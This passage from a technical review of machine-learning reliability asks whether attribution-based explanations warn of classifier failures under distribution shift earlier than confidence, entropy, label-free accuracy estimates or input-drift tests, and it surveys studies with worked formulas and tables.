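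$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\Big(1-\rho\big(E_t(x),\,E_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big).$$

A drift of 0 means the order of the words did not change, and a drift of 1 means the two orders are unrelated. The stabilization point is the first epoch where the average of its drift and the next epoch's drift is no higher than the run's median drift.

Dhayalkar trained two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and to judge whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). Every run reached its stabilization point at epoch 3, after which accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

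That regularity probably comes from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of D₃ and D₄, which is also the value the rule checks at epoch 3. Drifts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would count as stable from epoch 3, even though the attributions were still changing a great deal.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by putting a marker that matched the label at the start of 80 percent of the training texts and leaving the validation texts unmarked. The marker's share of the attribution peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high. That share exposed a shortcut that someone watching only validation accuracy could have missed, but computing it requires knowing the marker. The drift measure gave the same stabilization point as before. A model that adopts a shortcut early and keeps it will have low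 drift.

Dhayalkar did not test whether drift predicts accuracy on shifted data. The unmarked validation texts were a mild shift for models trained with markers, and the best accuracy of these models was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower there than that of models trained without markers. But the study did not check whether runs with more drift lost more accuracy. The paper suggests that stopping at the stabilization point can preserve or improve robustness, but it still contains a drafting note beside this claim with a proposal to remove it. Putting the wrong marker on new texts would be a harder test.

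### Do people notice a cue they don't suspect?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. They gave some networks a shortcut by adding a visual cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed the network's prediction to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

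The table shows the structural similarity between the heatmaps for tagged images and an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag.

| Heatmap method and network | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, network uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, network does not | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients, network uses the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients, network does not | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

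In the dog photos, the heatmaps marked the tag about as clearly whether or not the network used it, so a bright patch on a suspicious object is weak evidence of a shortcut. The heatmaps also did not reliably show that a network depended on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had no hint about the cue, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps, while a sound classifier got 4 with heatmaps. The heatmaps raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the defective classifier. Telling people about possible cues did not change its rating with heatmaps. The rating fell to 2 only with a method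 that measures a network's response to concepts the user names.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain the evidence in a form people can't see. For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's heatmaps which group it belonged to. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the cue. Its accuracy was higher, at 84 to 90 percent, on pictures from the affected class that did not contain the cue.

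This shows that people can overlook information in heatmaps. But the classifier was trained on networks with the same shortcut as the test networks, so the result doesn't show that software can find a cue nobody has thought of.

Bolaños and colleagues' search comes closer because nobody has to name the cue. It keeps the tenth of each audio clip that mattered most to the classifier and has six audio-language models describe it. Another language model then picks out descriptions that recur for one class but not the others, and the search keeps those that at least three of the six models support. The search found laughter, male speech and "speaking", three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. The fourth, wind, appeared only as "continuous sound".

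A person still has to judge the list. For applause, the list for the classifier trained without laughter included "beep" and "explosion", neither of which was a planted cue. Laughter was absent from that list, but this doesn't prove that the search ignores unused cues, because the classifier's clips apparently contained no laughter. The clock is better evidence, because the search correctly left it out even though it was present in the dog clips, but it is a single case.

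### Ranking models by their attributions

Someone who suspects a shortcut can use attributions to choose between models. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They used ten examples from the new domain, so their method gives a warning slightly later than one that uses only familiar data.

One shortcut Singhal and colleagues studied is to assume that a sentence implies any run of words within it. "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" contains the words "the manager knew the athlete" but doesn't imply them. If a model uses this shortcut, the shared words should receive high attribution. They turned this expectation into a score, which they call a factor, and predicted that models with higher scores would do worse. For another shortcut, which accepts any complete clause as true, they measured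 the attribution on words such as "unless".

The table shows how often each method put two models in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time. The models had similar architectures, and most had received different amounts of extra training on the new domain.

| New domain | Accuracy on ten examples | Best factor for the suspected shortcut | Best general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases with swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 74.3% |
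| Runs of shared words | 90.6% | 91.3% | 69.2% |
| Complete clauses | 81.6% | 87.1% | 75.2% |

The right factor helped a little, but counting correct answers on the ten examples was nearly as good and much better than the general factors. Counting had an advantage here because the shortcut tends to give the wrong answer on the examples in most of these collections, so accuracy directly measured reliance on the shortcut. Choosing a factor is also risky, since a second factor aimed at the same shortcut was right only 76.2 percent of the time for the swapped words.

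Attributions helped most when two models were almost equally good. In one synthetic task, two models had true accuracies of 95 and 98 percent. A factor based on attributions always ranked them correctly, while accuracy on ten examples did so only 58 percent of the time. If the models' errors are independent, they will tie with perfect scores in about half of such ten-example samples.

Comparisons between architectures were less reliable. On the paraphrases, one factor ranked two pairs of models wrongly in every sample and two other pairs correctly in 99.6 percent of samples. The factor differed consistently between models, but these differences did not reliably match their accuracy.

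### Predicting which rule a model has learned

The best evidence for forecasting failure from familiar data alone comes from small artificial tasks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, a model could get every answer right either by counting the two kinds of parenthesis or by checking that they were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. All the models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but some accepted every string of the new kind and others rejected almost all of them.

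Using only familiar strings, the researchers looked for an attention head, a component that weighs the positions in a string, whose weights marked where too many parentheses had closed. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96 percent mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. The head was present in 68 percent of the models that mostly followed the rule.

When similar models were available for comparison, a model's depth and training settings predicted the rule better than the head did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. For models with a new combination of settings, the settings predicted the rule barely better than chance (0.54), while the head was still somewhat informative (0.73).

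An explanation didn't have to be causally faithful to give a useful forecast. In another 79 models, which turned English statements into questions, a similar head predicted the rule with an AUC of 0.76, even though disabling it left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged. But the researchers had designed both tasks and knew which two rules to look for. With an ordinary model, they would first have to identify the competing rules.

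### Representation geometry

Geometric measures avoid that problem because nobody has to interpret them. The activations for all the photos of one class form a cloud of points, and Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured its shape. For P classes, their theory gives

$$N = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

where N is the number of dimensions needed to keep the classes separable after a random projection. D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their spread, and Ψ, the utility, falls when the network compresses them wastefully. A smaller D makes familiar classes easier to separate. But networks with a low D and Ψ tended to do worse on new classes, which Chou and colleagues attribute to overspecialised features.

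They then tested 20 ImageNet architectures, each with an older set of weights and a newer set that was more accurate on ImageNet. They trained a new final layer for each of nine other image collections and predicted that the weights with the higher D and Ψ would do better. Their table gives predictions for 14 of the architectures, and these were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 percent. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37 percent of the time.

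Always choosing the older weights would have done almost as well as using the geometry, with 85 of the 126 comparisons right, or 67 percent. The geometry favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and its seven additional correct choices all came from the other one. It was right in only one of nine comparisons for one large vision transformer and four of nine for another. It also had no advantage on corrupted photos of the same classes, where accuracy on clean photos was the best predictor.

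Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, followed networks through training instead. They linked each photo's activations to those of its nearest neighbours in the same class and measured the complexity of the resulting graph. Across saved versions of a network, complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on shifted data. The average length of the activation vectors had a slightly stronger correlation, at −0.91. Both measures and accuracy can change steadily during training, so a strong correlation may reflect little more than training time.

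The complexity measure picked the version from epoch 199, which was the most accurate on the shifted data, but a rule of always taking the last version would have picked it too. On a second set of shifted photos, the measure picked the version from epoch 20. This is puzzling because Hazratian and Zia say they used the same versions and computed the measure only from familiar photos, so the choice should have been the same.

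Geometry did worse for language models. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small ones and measured the effective rank of the matrix that turns the final activations into word scores:

$$\mathcal{R} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Here p_k is the k-th singular value's share of the total. Each singular value measures the matrix's strength in one direction. If four directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 4. Models with almost the same loss on familiar text had very different effective ranks, which depended strongly on training settings such as batch size. Loss on unfamiliar text closely followed loss on familiar text, not effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried other geometric measures and the final-layer activations themselves, and none reliably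 predicted performance.

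## Do explanations warn better than simpler signals?

Explanations help predict which individual answers are wrong, but there is little evidence that they warn of falling accuracy earlier than simpler signals do. In the graph simulations, a simple test of the inputs gave at least as early a warning. Explanations can also point to the feature behind the change.

The owner of a wildlife camera already has the new photos and the classifier's outputs. Explanations take extra computation, so they are worth having only if they reveal something the photos and outputs don't.

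### Confidence and entropy

Suppose a classifier gives K labels the probabilities p₁ to p_K. Its confidence q is the largest of them, and its normalised entropy S measures how evenly they are spread:

$$q = \max_k p_k, \qquad S = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k .$$

Entropy is 0 if one label has all the probability and 1 if all labels are equally likely. If "badger", "fox" and "otter" get probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.63. If they get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, confidence is still 0.5, but entropy rises to 0.95.

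Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed confidence in 2016 as a baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. Its weakness is that a classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 even when no label fits, so an animal classifier still labels a photo of a bicycle as an animal. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) notes that networks are often overconfident on such inputs.

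Models that answer questions about images make confident errors on damaged images too. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 such models 849 multiple-choice questions and damaged each image in 19 ways, each at five severities.

| Answer before and after the damage | Share of cases | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
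| Right, then right | 39.9% | +0.029 |
| Right, then wrong | 12.0% | +0.106 |
| Wrong, then right | 4.8% | +0.012 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 43.2% | +0.012 |

Entropy rose most when the damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, so it can serve as a warning. It also rose a little when the answer stayed right, which means the models' outputs can weaken before their answers change, much as heatmaps do. But the signal is faint, since entropy rose by an average of only 0.03 across all cases while accuracy fell by 7 points.

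The new wrong answers were also far from hesitant. Sui and colleagues score the mismatch between confidence and correctness as 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. When an answer goes from right to wrong, the mismatch therefore changes by

$$q_{\text{after}} - (1 - q_{\text{before}}) = q_{\text{before}} + q_{\text{after}} - 1 .$$

The average change was 0.679, so the two confidences added up to 1.679 on average. The first can't exceed 1, which leaves an average confidence of at least 0.68 in the new wrong answers. (The shares in the table don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions whose answers tended to change under damage.)

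Whether confidence falls early enough also depends on the shift. In the malaria study, confidence fell more than accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise but less than accuracy under heavy Gaussian noise.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a classifier's probabilities were accurate, it would be right on 80 percent of the photos to which it gave a confidence of 0.8. Its average confidence on n new photos would then estimate its accuracy:

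$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i .$$

Four photos with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 give an estimate of 80 percent. Since networks tend to be overconfident, such estimates are usually too high. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to modern networks in 2017, divides the label scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \max_k \frac{e^{z_{ik}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_{ij}/T}} .$$

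If two labels score 4 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers confidence in the top label from 0.98 to 0.88 but doesn't change which label is on top. Practitioners choose the T that makes average confidence equal accuracy on labelled photos from familiar cameras, and hope it also works for photos from new cameras.

Average thresholded confidence, from 2022, counts photos instead. One picks a threshold t so that the share of familiar photos with a confidence above t equals the accuracy on them. The estimate for new photos is the share above the same threshold:

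$$\hat A_{\text{thr}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : q_i > t\} .$$

With t = 0.7, the four photos above give an estimate of 75 percent. A related method from 2021, difference of confidences, estimates accuracy from the fall in average confidence. In its simplest form, if accuracy on familiar data is 90 percent and average confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the estimate is 80 percent.

Agreement requires a second model, g, and measures how often the two give the same answer:

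$$a = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = g(x_i)\} .$$

Whenever two models disagree, at least one is wrong. If they agree on a share *a* of inputs, their error rates therefore add up to at least 1 − *a*, and their average accuracy is at most (1 + *a*)/2. Two models that agree on 70 percent of photos can't average more than 85 percent accuracy, and they may do much worse if they share mistakes. A 2022 method, agreement-on-the-line, fits a line that relates agreement on new data to agreement on familiar data across many models, and assumes that accuracy follows the same line. If the line were "new = 1.2 × familiar − 0.3", a model with 90 percent accuracy on familiar data would get an estimate of 78 percent on new data. (The real method first rescales the percentages.) *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites an earlier paper, from 2004, that used disagreement on unlabelled data to check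 classifiers.

### Where the estimates fail

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten label-free methods, including these last three, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods did well on artificial corruption but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera, background or region. Earlier studies had relied mainly on artificial corruption, which made the methods look more dependable than they are. *ODP-Bench* scored the methods largely on whether they ranked accuracies correctly, which is a different task from detecting that one model has started to get worse. None of the ten uses explanations, so we don't know whether attribution drift would do better on the natural shifts.

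According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), performance estimation methods commonly rely only on evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become biased under shift. The paper addresses this by adding evidence from a large general-purpose model. Attributions have the same weakness because they also come from the model under test.

Every label-free method also needs some assumption about the shift. Decker and colleagues note that other researchers have proved it impossible to estimate performance without labels if the shift can be of any kind. Concept shift, for example, can leave confidence, agreement and heatmaps unchanged. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several assumptions that others have made, such as that the probabilities remain accurate on the new data or that the mix of labels stays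 about the same. Its own method also uses some labelled data.

Even if average confidence matches accuracy on familiar data, the two can differ when the mix of labels changes. Suppose 80 percent of the classifier's answers on familiar cameras are "badger", with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.90. The rest are "otter", with an average confidence of 0.52 and an accuracy of 0.60. Overall confidence and accuracy are then both 0.84. If the shares are reversed on a river camera but the figures for each label stay the same, average confidence falls to 0.60 and accuracy falls to 0.66.

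Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this by calibrating each class separately. They report that networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, as in the example. Their full method, which also combines several kinds of confidence score, reduced the estimation error by 43 percent in real-world classification compared with the best existing methods. Simpler signals are therefore still improving, and explanations have to outperform the improved versions to count as better warnings.

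### Tests of the inputs

Input-drift tests don't use the classifier's outputs at all. The maximum mean discrepancy, one of the more flexible, compares the similarity of items within two sets with their similarity across the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}, \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2s^2} .$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. x and x′ come from the old data, y and y′ come from the new data, and s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose half the old photos are dark (0) and half are bright (1), all the new ones are dark, and s = 1. A dark and a bright photo then have a similarity of 0.61. The average similarity is 0.80 among the old photos, 1 among the new ones and 0.80 between old and new, so the result is 0.20. It would be the same if all the new photos were bright, though the classifier might find those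 easier.

Such tests therefore can't distinguish harm from improvement, but they can be quick. At thresholds that gave no false alarms, Szandala and Raczkowski's test on the number of links per node raised an alarm a median of 8 steps before coverage failed, compared with 3 for their original explanation alarm. Average entropy didn't raise an alarm before coverage failed at any threshold, though it would probably have done better if measured against accuracy, which tends to fail later than coverage.

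### Attributions as detectors of unfamiliar images

*GAIA* (2023) uses attributions to recognise images that belong to none of a classifier's categories. It starts from the gradients of a class score s that Grad-CAM uses. One version counts the share of the n cells u in a feature map A_k where the gradient isn't zero:

$$d_k = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{u : \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(u)} \neq 0\Big\} .$$

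d_k is the share of a map's cells that have a non-zero gradient, so it is 0.14 if 7 of 49 cells do and 0.86 if 42 do. The method combines these shares over many feature maps into one score. Unfamiliar images produce far fewer zero gradients, as if almost every part of the picture contributed to the answer. A second version uses the average gradient of each map, which takes more extreme values on unfamiliar images.

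The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed with its threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The competing detectors in the third column adjust the network's activations and don't use attributions.

| Familiar images | Confidence | Best rival without attributions | Gradient count | Average gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-34) | 51% | 26% | 3% | 13% |
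| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-34) | 83% | 75% | 29% | 69% |
| ImageNet (BiT-S) | 77% | 32% | 53% | 37% |

Both versions beat confidence in every comparison, and the gradient count did extremely well on the two small-image collections. But on ImageNet neither version beat the best competing method, although that method needs careful tuning. Anyone choosing a detector would also need to know in advance which version suits the data.

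The gradient count can do worse than confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images. With another network trained on CIFAR-100, the count missed 87 percent of TinyImageNet pictures, which show similar everyday objects, while confidence missed 77 percent. *GAIA* also performs poorly on transformers.

No correct label was available for these unfamiliar images, so every answer was wrong by design. The same alarm would be false on unusual photos that the classifier still gets right. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* makes this criticism of such detectors in general.

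People looking at heatmaps may not notice that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared heatmaps of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing with heatmaps of the same pictures from networks trained on other things. For plain gradients, the heatmaps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity of 0.70 to those from the clothing network, but the rank correlation between pixels was only 0.001. The heatmaps looked alike although they ranked the pixels in unrelated ways. Software might still detect the difference, and the comparison isn't quite a test of detection, since a monitor in use has only one network.

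The same researchers showed 54 people the outputs of dog-breed classifiers. When the dogs belonged to breeds missing from a classifier's training data, people rejected the classifier mainly because its labels were wrong, and the heatmaps had little influence.

### Attributions as predictors of errors

*Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021) is the most direct test of what explanations add beyond confidence. Ye and Durrett trained the language model RoBERTa to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, then applied it to three other datasets. In one, SQuAD-Adversarial, each passage ends with a misleading sentence that resembles the question.

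For each answer, they computed LIME attributions φᵢ for the words and added them up by word type and by where the words stood:

$$F_v = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{word } i \text{ has property } v} \varphi_i .$$

If the names in a question have attributions of 0.3 and 0.2, the feature "proper nouns in the question" is the sum, 0.5. Ye and Durrett trained a second classifier on 500 labelled examples from the new collection to predict from such features whether an answer was right. They then ranked the questions by predicted reliability, let the model answer only those above a cutoff, and averaged its F1 over every possible cutoff. If the questions were ranked randomly, this average would equal the model's ordinary F1.

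| Information used to rank the answers | SQuAD-Adversarial | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Confidence | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Top five probabilities and text lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, with word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, with attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Confidence, after retraining the model on the 500 examples | 92.7 | 77.6 | 82.5 |

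Attributions helped on all three collections. On SQuAD-Adversarial, they accounted for about half of the gain over confidence, probably because the misleading sentence usually contains the wrong name, and a model that gives weight to the names in the question is less likely to be misled. On the two more natural collections, they added only 1.1 and 1.6 points to the gains from simpler features. On a sentence-pair task, the simpler features raised error-prediction accuracy from 50.5 to 74.0 percent, and attributions raised it to 75.0 percent.

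Retraining the model on the same 500 labels and using its plain confidence worked better than using explanations on two of the three collections (last row of the table). Retraining isn't possible for someone who can only query the model, which is the situation Ye and Durrett had in mind.

Those labels alone would have been enough to show the loss of accuracy. The model answered 85.5 percent of questions exactly right on SQuAD but 62.1 percent on SQuAD-Adversarial, and a sample of 500 measures either figure to within about 4 points. Similarly, in experiments by Singhal and colleagues, counting right answers on ten examples ranked models almost as well as the best attributions did. The method is therefore useful for deciding which answers to withhold after a shift, but not for detecting the shift.

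To give a warning, an error predictor would have to work on a shift it has no labels for. Ye and Durrett's predictor worked when transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, beating confidence by 1.2 to 1.3 points. When trained on SQuAD-Adversarial and applied to either of those two datasets, it did about 4 points worse than confidence.

In *CATfOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) repeated the setup on six unfamiliar datasets and found that attributions from attention or gradients, which take less computation than Shapley values, did as well and sometimes better. They also added machine-written variants of the questions to the model's training data. For error predictors that used only the model's confidence, this alone raised accuracy by about 5 percent on average. Better confidence scores can therefore improve error prediction without any explanation.

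### What an explanation adds to an alarm

When confidence drops or an input test detects a change, the owner still has to decide what to do. Decker and colleagues point out that retraining may be unavoidable if the relation between inputs and answers has changed, but it won't repair a faulty sensor. An explanation can help distinguish such cases. If the stripes' share of the attribution falls while the outline's share stays the same, the owner can check the night photos or add more of them to the training data. An input test could show that the photos have become darker, but not which cue the classifier has stopped using.

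This information isn't always reliable. Decker and colleagues warn that a model may still perform well when an important feature shifts, and that attributions are sensitive to small disturbances, so the explanation could point to the wrong feature.

Adding an explanation alarm to an existing one also raises the number of false alarms. If the two have false-alarm rates r₁ and r₂ and err independently, the chance that at least one goes off falsely is

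$$r = 1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2) .$$

If two independent alarms each have a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 9.75 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, each would have to run at about 2.5 percent, which makes both slower or less sensitive. To make up for this, the explanation alarm has to catch enough failures that the other alarm misses.

These signals differ greatly in how much computation they need. Confidence needs no extra computation because it comes with the answer, and a gradient takes roughly one extra pass through the network. Ye and Durrett's attributions took 2,048 queries per question, so a service with 10,000 questions a day would need about 20 million extra queries to explain every answer. Explaining a random sample would be enough to track average drift. Computing explanations only after a simpler signal has raised an alarm would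 avoid most of the computation and the extra false alarms, but the explanations could then never give the first warning.
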